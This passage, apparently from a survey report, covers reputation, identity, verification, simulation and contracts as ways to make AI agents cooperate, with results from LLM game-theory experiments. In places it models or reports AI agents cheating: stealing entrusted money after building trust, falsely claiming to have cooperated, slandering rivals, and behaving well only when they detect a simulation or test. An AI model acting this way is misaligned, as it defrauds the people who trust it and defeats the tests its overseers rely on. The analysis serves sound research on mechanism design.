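Paul Resnick and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on eBay, published in 2006, in which an established dealer sold matched sets of vintage postcards, some under its usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they saw the established name. In a second comparison, one or two negative ratings on a new name made no detectable difference. At an 8% premium, a seller that takes payment for one item and sends nothing gains about as much as its good name would add over 12 sales of similar items.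 Reputation alone may therefore be a weak deterrent for a seller that can easily start again under a new name.

### Building a good name in order to spend it

A good name also gives an agent more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose business grows with both its rating and the length of its record. In each round, it either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. If we ignore the cost of good service and any deposit, theft brings in more than honest work in that round when:

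money handled × (share it can steal − fee) > cost of starting again

A fixed price for a new identity deters small agents from stealing but has little effect on the most trusted ones. Suppose an agent earns a 2% fee, can steal 80% of what it handles, and pays $50 for a new identity. If it handles $50 a week, theft brings in $40, which doesn't cover the new identity. If it handles $10,000 a week, theft brings in $7,950 after paying for the new identity, while honest work brings in $200. The thief then loses its fees until it has rebuilt its business, so theft is worthwhile if rebuilding takes less than about 39 weeks.

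An agent may not need a new name after stealing. In one version of the model, the thief keeps its identity and receives one bad review. If the latest review has a weight of 5%, the theft lowers a rating of 0.95 only to 0.90. A marketplace that averages ratings this way treats one large theft much like one slow delivery. It would do better to weight reviews by the money at stake and to report serious misconduct separately.

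In the model, a customer who sends more business to highly rated agents rewards honesty but also increases the amount those agents could take by cheating once. Gatta and colleagues examine one form of binding commitment, a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. Without such a commitment, customers can limit the danger by not entrusting an agent with much more than its future business is worth to it.

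### Which agent does the record describe?

A seller's name on eBay usually belongs to one person or firm, whose habits change slowly. *AI Identity* (2026) lists several ways AI agents differ. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. Many agents have no memory between sessions, so nothing stable connects the agent that earned a rating to the one that now uses it.

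Updates may be the most common problem. An operator can replace the underlying model and keep the agent's name, and Affonso's tests showed that a newer version may cooperate far less than an older one. Changing the agent's instructions can have the same effect and is even harder for an outsider to notice.

An operator that can run many copies of an agent under one name may profit from cheating even when a single agent would not. In the earlier example with G = 3 and δ = 0.9, an agent that cheated once gained 1 but lost 18 in future cooperation. Suppose its operator launches 100 copies under the same name for a single round, and they all cheat. If every partner trusts the name and the record updates only after the round, the operator gains 100 more than it would from honesty. It still loses only 18 if it would have run just one copy in later rounds. Limiting how many deals one name can have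 open at a time would prevent this.

Several schemes proposed in 2025 and 2026 aim to give agents more reliable identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which use cryptography to make each name unique without a central registry. It distinguishes these from attributes that many agents may share, which can narrow down an agent's identity but not establish it.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, has three registries. They record agents' identities, clients' feedback, and further evidence, such as proof of the hardware an agent runs on. Gatta and colleagues point out that the identity registry shows which blockchain address controls an agent but not who owns that address. The same person can abandon one identity and register another.

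*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "negative credentials", which are cryptographic records of misconduct, and watermarks that let an agent prove which model it runs. It also argues that reputation should be specific to a task, since an agent that reviews code well may be poor at creative writing. The watermark would help when an agent is updated, because the agent could prove which model it now runs. A negative credential deters an agent only if the agent can't discard the identity it is attached to.

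So a full solution would have to connect a name to both the software and a person or company that others can hold responsible. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work hasn't fully addressed how to verify the link between an agent's user, its code and the responsibility for its actions. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction had established a legal liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026.

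### Language models with a public record

Even with reliable names and accurate records, language models may not use reputation well. Tewolde and colleagues, whose results on repeated play appeared earlier, compared several ways of helping selfish models to cooperate. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested it with every mix of partners in four games:

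- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the example game with G = 2.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods:** the earlier three-player game with a shared pot that grows by half.

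With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, players met new partners each round. In the basic version they saw each partner's last three rounds, and in the extended version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. The other two mechanisms were a mediator, which acted for players who delegated to it, and a contract, which attached payments to players' actions.

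The table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% |
| Basic reputation | 32% | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% |
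| Extended reputation | 23% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% |
| No mechanism | 7% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% |

Reputation ranked last among the mechanisms in every game, and in the Traveler's Dilemma it was no better than having no mechanism. This is surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that the extended version can support full cooperation in equilibrium, as the other mechanisms can. In an earlier experiment they cite, people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

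The extended version should have worked better, because only its records let an agent distinguish a justified defection from an unjustified one. But the extra information, or the way the researchers presented it, seems to have confused the models. Reputation also tended to work better when the models saw fewer past rounds. The same was true when another round was less likely, although that should have made a good reputation less valuable.

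The models' behaviour suggests why reputation failed. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record at all, so a good record didn't bring the reward that the theory requires. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. All but the Gemini models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, so many records were bad from the start. In their reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players 58% of the time and never mentioned reciprocity.

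The Gemini models did best overall, but under basic reputation Qwen3-30B and Claude earned the most and Gemini without reasoning earned the least. In the simulation where the more successful models spread, the average rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediators and contracts. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation because players kept changing partners.

Reputation did very well in one other game, a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues used as a check. Each player earned 5 points if both hunted stag. Players averaged 4.96 points with basic reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. In a stag hunt, a player only needs reassurance that its partner will cooperate, and a good record provides it. In the other four games, a player also has to resist the temptation to exploit that partner.

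### When gossip worked

Zhu and colleagues found that reputation can sustain high cooperation among language models. Their agents played the donation game without ever meeting the same partner twice. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers told all the agents to pursue their own long-term payoff.

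| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The models the researchers class as reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a known last round, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. They cooperated more as δ rose. So they seem to have cooperated because a good reputation benefited them. Some of the chat models cooperated even when a good reputation didn't benefit them.

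Zhu and colleagues also tested false praise and slander by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused the others of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that had cheated them. In another test, donors could post false reports about themselves. The stronger reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest, while weaker ones sometimes defected and claimed to have helped, which eventually lowered their own payoffs. The slander test included only two attackers, though, and an operator that can create names for free could add two hundred.

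Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the written gossip messages with a 0 or a 1 and gave the agents no shared meaning for these signals. Even after the researchers explained that 1 was positive, several models cooperated less than they had with written gossip. A sentence can explain why a refusal was unfair and tell the other agents what behaviour the community expects.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a reputation system called RepuNet. Each agent described its partners in words, scored them from −1 to 1, passed on gossip and decided whom to deal with again. The agents faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

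| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| With neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip contributed little here, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the one game where the researchers measured its tone. Agents that hear only praise can learn whom to seek out but not whom to avoid, and these agents learned whom to avoid mainly from their own dealings.

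Reputation worked in these two studies but not in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues. Two features of the study by Ren and colleagues made it easier for reputation to work. Some agents had prosocial preferences, so there were cooperators from the start. Agents could also drop a partner they disliked, so they could isolate a cheat without defecting. In the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, every agent was selfish and had randomly assigned partners, so agents could punish a cheat only by defecting, which risked giving them a bad record.

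Zhu and colleagues' agents were all selfish and couldn't choose their partners, so altruists can't explain the results. Verbal judgements are a more likely reason, since some models did badly without them. The agents also had an easier task, because only one agent acts at a time in the donation game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both choose at once, and each has to guess how the other will read its record. In the main tests, all the agents in a community ran on the same model, so they probably judged each other by similar standards. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models, and a few defectors can quickly spoil the records of everyone who retaliates against them.

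These explanations suggest that a marketplace should let agents explain their ratings and refuse to deal with a partner. Neither feature would make a mixed population as cooperative as the agents in these experiments unless its members also rewarded partners with good records.

### Learning to protect a reputation

Developers could also train agents to handle reputation. This is difficult because an agent's action affects its rewards only through a long chain of events. If it helps someone, the recipient posts a rating, later partners see the rating, and some of them help in return. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have to learn this link from noisy experience, and they often end up always helping or never helping.

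Lin and colleagues avoid this by having the agent learn a model of how the others rate and respond. The agent then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its rating, the others' responses and, through them, its own payoff. Suppose giving 0.1 more lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 but improves its rating enough that each of its next ten donors gives 0.01 more. With G = 3, the agent gains 10 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.3, so the extra help is worthwhile. If the recipient is rated so badly that helping it would lower the agent's own rating, the same calculation leads the agent to refuse.

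The researchers placed one learner in an established population that followed rules such as simple standing or stern judging. It learned when to help and when to refuse using only public observations, and reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Agents trained with four standard or reputation-based methods ended up treating everyone the same whenever the task required them to discriminate.

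This experiment shows that a selfish agent can learn to fit in with a community that already has good rules, but not that such rules would emerge among learners. The method also trains an agent to rate others in whatever way benefits itself. This can lead to fair ratings under a well-designed rule, but where slander benefits the agent, the same training would presumably teach it to slander.

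## What can verification and binding commitment do that promises cannot?

An agent learns only how a partner treated others from that partner's reputation. Some partners can also prove the fact that matters, or arrange the deal so that they would lose by cheating.

### Proof and silence

Suppose second-hand bikes are worth anything from $50 to $90 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows what its bike is worth and has a free mechanic's report that nobody can forge, but doesn't have to show it. Buyers pay what they expect a bike to be worth.

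If no seller showed a report, every bike would sell for the average, $70, so sellers of bikes worth more than that would show their reports. The remaining bikes would then be worth $60 on average, so sellers of bikes worth between $60 and $70 would show their reports too. The average would fall to $55, then $52.50, and so on, until only the worst bike had no report. Buyers can therefore assume that a bike without a report is the worst one.

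Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. It also applies to honesty. If honest agents could prove their honesty without any downside, any agent that offered no proof would be a deceiver.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons why unravelling can fail. One is that proof may be costly. If the report costs $5, sellers of bikes worth less than $60 don't buy it. Their bikes sell for $55, which is also what the seller of a $60 bike would have left after paying for it.

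Buyers may also not know whether a seller could have supplied proof. Suppose one seller in nine can't get a report. Bikes without a report then sell for $60, and sellers whose bikes are worth less than that hide their reports. Two-thirds of the sellers who show no report are hiding one, but buyers can't tell which. As long as few AI agents can prove anything about themselves, a lack of proof is weak evidence against any of them.

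Having evidence can hurt an agent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who prefer to keep the receiver uninformed, because a fully informed receiver would offer them only the minimum they would accept. In some equilibria, these senders do worse than they would if they had no evidence to show. For example, if a buyer's agent could prove its price limit but doesn't, sellers might assume that it can pay a lot.

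A sender's ability to commit in advance to what it will reveal also matters. Commitment makes its messages more believable if it can't prove its claims, but if it can, commitment lets it withhold some facts without receivers assuming the worst. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested these opposite predictions in the laboratory. People mostly responded in the predicted directions, though some didn't behave as the theory says.

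### Inspecting at random

An agent can also inspect a partner that offers no proof. Occasional inspections are enough if the partner can't predict them.

Suppose a seller's agent has promised to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The buyer's agent plans to cooperate too, but with probability r it first checks what the seller is about to do, and defects if it finds cheating. The seller gets G by cooperating. If it cheats, it gets 1 when the buyer checks and G + 1 otherwise, or G + 1 − Gr on average. Inspection therefore deters cheating if:

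**Gr ≥ 1**

This is the same condition as for similarity and repeated play, with r in place of b or δ. When G = 3, the buyer has to check at least one deal in three.

A deposit lowers this rate. If a seller caught cheating also forfeits a deposit of F, the buyer needs to check only 1/(G + F) of deals. With G = 3 and F = 17, that is one deal in 20.

A larger deposit doesn't make up for inaccurate checks, though. Suppose checks catch every cheat but also wrongly condemn 10% of the honest sellers they examine. At the lowest rate of checking that still deters cheating, an honest seller loses about 0.11 per deal, whatever the size of the deposit. A larger deposit allows fewer checks, so wrong verdicts are rarer, but each one costs the seller proportionally more.

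The buyer also needs a reason to keep checking, because checks that take effort stop being worthwhile once nearly everyone is honest, as in Frank's example of the blush.

### Simulating a partner at a cost

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out what happens when one player can pay to run the other's program in advance and see what it will do, a kind of inspection that suits software.

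In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can first pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, in which case she trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table gives Alice's gain first, in thousands of dollars.

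| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she walks away. If she can, there is also an equilibrium in which both sides randomise:

- Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equal when Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so she has to simulate at least five times in six to deter cheating.
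- Simulation saves Alice 100 whenever the assistant would have defected. It is worth 7 to her only if that happens at least 7% of the time, so Bobble defects exactly that often.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000 instead, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Cheaper simulation therefore reduces defection without changing how often Alice simulates. If simulation cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away.

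Alice would gain more if she could bind herself to simulating Bobble slightly more than five times in six. Bobble would then never defect, and she would average about $19,200. Even when simulation is cheap, the old equilibrium remains, in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that both sides can gain from simulation when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. This condition holds when letting that player commit to an action beforehand would leave both better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. Barring certain ties in the payoffs, simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as the payoff deducted for simulating is small enough.

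Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner then protects their savings with a four-letter password. The first partner could steal the money by guessing the password, but would go to jail if the guess were wrong. With 456,976 possible passwords, the first partner wouldn't try. But if the first partner could easily simulate how the second chooses a password, they would steal the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

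These results assume that a simulation reveals the partner's exact action. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a hundred test runs may show how often an agent cheats but not whether it will cheat next time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that simulation can then become useless. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if the partner cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. Once she has paid for a simulation, she will trust any program that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, because she gains on average by doing so. The partner therefore submits a program that cooperates just over 83.3% of the time. Alice's gain from trusting it is too small to cover the cost of the simulation, so she walks away without simulating.

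The result changes if Alice can also trust the partner partially, gaining 10 if it cooperates and losing 25 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the partner cooperates more than about 88% of the time. The partner gains more from full trust, so it has a reason to stay above that level. At 88%, Alice gains nearly 6 on average, which is more than the simulation cost of 2. An agent that can only estimate how reliable its partners are should therefore be able to offer them smaller deals as well as large ones.

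### Programs that read each other's code

In Alice's game, only one side sees the other's program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which both do. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, the simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has two rules:

1. If the other program's code is identical to this code, cooperate.
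2. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz proved that such equilibria can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff, even in a game played only once.

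But the two programs have to match exactly. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls these equilibria extremely fragile for this reason. Two charities' AI systems, for instance, would probably not match, because they would have different code for their different causes.

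One remedy is for a program to look for a proof of what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit DupocBot if the proof system never proves anything false.

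Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists.

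It is hard to predict what such programs will do. How DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection, was an open question until November 2026, when Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They checked their results by computer. They also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other, as agents with a similarity score do. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

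Proofs are unlikely to work for language models, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Running the other program is easier. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with 1% probability, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates without simulating, which takes about 100 steps on average. All the others then copy that response, so both programs cooperate.

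With G = 3, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 4 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.03. It would get 3 by cooperating. The other program can also be written in any way, as long as it cooperates.

This design fails with three players because each simulation would start almost two more on average, and their number would grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they all stop. Simulation can then support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all the payoffs that exact matching can.

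### Agents that suspect a simulation

A deceiver that recognises a simulation can cooperate there and defect in reality. Suppose Bobble's assistant defects unless it notices that Alice is simulating it. To deter Bobble, Alice has to catch the assistant at least five times in six. If it notices more than one simulation in six, she can't catch it that often even if she simulates it every time. Models sometimes remark that a setting seems artificial, as GLM 5.3 did in Perrault and Wilder's experiments, but that doesn't show they could reliably tell a test from a real deal.

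An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation or the real game has a reason to behave well in both. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it for real. If the simulated agents don't watch a simulation of their own, the real agents know they are real because they have watched one, so they defect.

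Now suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on, except that at each level there is a 1% chance that no further simulation runs. Every agent then sees what a real agent might see, and has only a 1% chance of being real. Suppose all the agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. With G = 3, an agent that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect in turn, and its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore has a 1% chance of gaining 1 and a 99% chance of losing 2.

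Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The chance of another simulation serves as δ, so cooperation requires Gδ ≥ 1. The setting also has the drawbacks of repeated play, including equilibria in which one agent extorts an unfair share from the other.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

Sometimes an agent can't prove one fact without revealing another that its partner could use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which two countries, A and B, dispute a territory. A proposes a split, and they fight if B refuses. Only B knows whether its army is strong.

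Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong B accepts no less than 0.6, and a weak B no less than 0.2. If A thinks there is a one-third chance that B is strong, its best offer is 0.2. That gives A 0.8 if B is weak and 0.2 if B is strong and fights, or 0.6 on average. Offering 0.6 would guarantee peace but leave A only 0.4.

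A strong B could avoid war by letting A's inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences that A could attack. Even if A then offered 0.6, B would gain nothing over fighting and would risk the attack. So B keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. B's program reveals the state of B's army only if A's program is bound to leave the weak point alone and to offer a strong B 0.7. A strong B then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and A gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. They prove that agents with this ability can reach any efficient outcome that each prefers to being punished by the others.

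An extension of Oesterheld's design avoids an endless loop in which each program waits for the other. With a small probability, all the programs disclose and cooperate unconditionally at the same time, which leaves them slightly exploitable.

An agent that shares its code may also reveal secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full. The box lets out only what the agents' rules allow and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything more. But the agents would still need to understand each other's commitments, which may be hard to find in the weights of two separately trained networks.

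### Contracts and mediators

If only one agent binds itself to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partner does best by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments can solve this problem but may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

A contract avoids this by changing the payoffs. Suppose both agents sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay its partner 1.5. With G = 3, a lone defector now gets 2.5 instead of 4, and its partner gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is then best whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 has this effect if the agents can always prove a breach. If they can prove only one breach in four, the payment has to be above 4.

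Even a one-sided promise of payment can help if it is binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments to make payments that depend on the outcome. If an agent binds itself to pay 2 whenever its partner cooperates, the partner will cooperate. The agent can then defect and keep 4 − 2 = 2, while the partner also gets 2. Both do better than under mutual defection, though not as well as under mutual cooperation.

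To enforce a contract, someone has to establish what happened and be able to penalize whoever cheated. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's $65 until the buyer has checked the bike. This protects the buyer from a seller who hides a cracked frame, but a dishonest buyer could claim that a sound frame is cracked. Whoever settles the dispute therefore needs evidence of the bike's condition when the seller handed it over.

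A mediator chooses the actions of the agents that delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too, and only 1 by staying out and defecting. If its partner stays out, delegating is as good as defecting. The mediator must control the agents' actions, for example through sole access to a bank account, and both agents must trust it to follow its rule, but it doesn't have to prove a breach or collect a fine.

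Language models seem able to use both tools, which came out ahead of repetition and reputation in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues.

Agents with no enforcer can sometimes bind themselves in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to disarmament, where each side removes a few weapons and checks that the other has done the same before continuing. Software agents could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain actions. This works only if neither side ever gains by stopping, which isn't possible to arrange in every game.

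### What deployed agents can use

Reading or simulating a partner's code is useless if the partner shows one program and runs another. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The partner's processor uses a built-in secret key to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the other agent compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code it examined. The other agent has to trust the chip's maker, but not the partner's operator.

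For a language model, the fingerprint would have to cover the instructions as well as the weights, since an operator could tell an approved model to lie. Even then, a matching fingerprint shows only which program is running, not whether it is honest. Every update would also change the fingerprint, so agents that cooperated only with agents whose fingerprints they recognised would face the same problem as Tennenholtz's identical programs.

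Agents could publish this kind of proof in the registries that ERC-8004 proposes. A signed identity lets a partner check whether a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not whether it is true.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that can hold a deposit and pay it out automatically. In *Making Credible Deals With AI*, Potham (2026) considers smart contracts and escrow usable even with AI systems that a developer doesn't control, but is unsure how well these mechanisms resist tampering. A smart contract can act only on the information it receives. It can return the buyer's $65 if a payment arrives late, but someone has to report that the bike is cracked.

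Cryptography also allows an agent to commit to a choice without revealing it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* describes the standard commitment scheme. The sender sends a coded message that the receiver can't read, and later sends a key that opens it. The sender can't change the choice in between. Two agents could exchange sealed prices this way, so that neither could adjust its price after seeing the other's. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) extends the idea to whole sets of rules. An auction organiser, for example, could commit to a secret minimum price, and the bidders would find out if the organiser broke its own rules. But an agent that has sealed a promise to cooperate can still defect, so it would also need something to lose, such as a deposit.

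Even together, these tools still fall well short of what the theory assumes. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the mutual transparency and ability to commit that their results require.

AI systems may also need a reason to believe people. Developers control what a model sees and often test it with invented scenarios, so a model may reasonably suspect that a real offer, such as payment for revealing that its goals differ from its developer's, is another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies never deceive models about such deals, reserve a special string of text for true statements, and compensate models that lose out by helping. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a sample policy, under which a company would promise not to lie between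 two "honesty tags", block outsiders from using them, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. The policy makes exceptions for text used in a model's initial training and for some safety tests on models that have learned not to rely on the tags. Potham points out that a model might still suspect that the string is a trap or that a signed contract is forged. Anthropic has said that it wants future models to see the constitution it wrote for Claude as an honest attempt to explain their situation, but a model can't check this statement of intent. No company appears to have adopted a policy like Forethought's yet.
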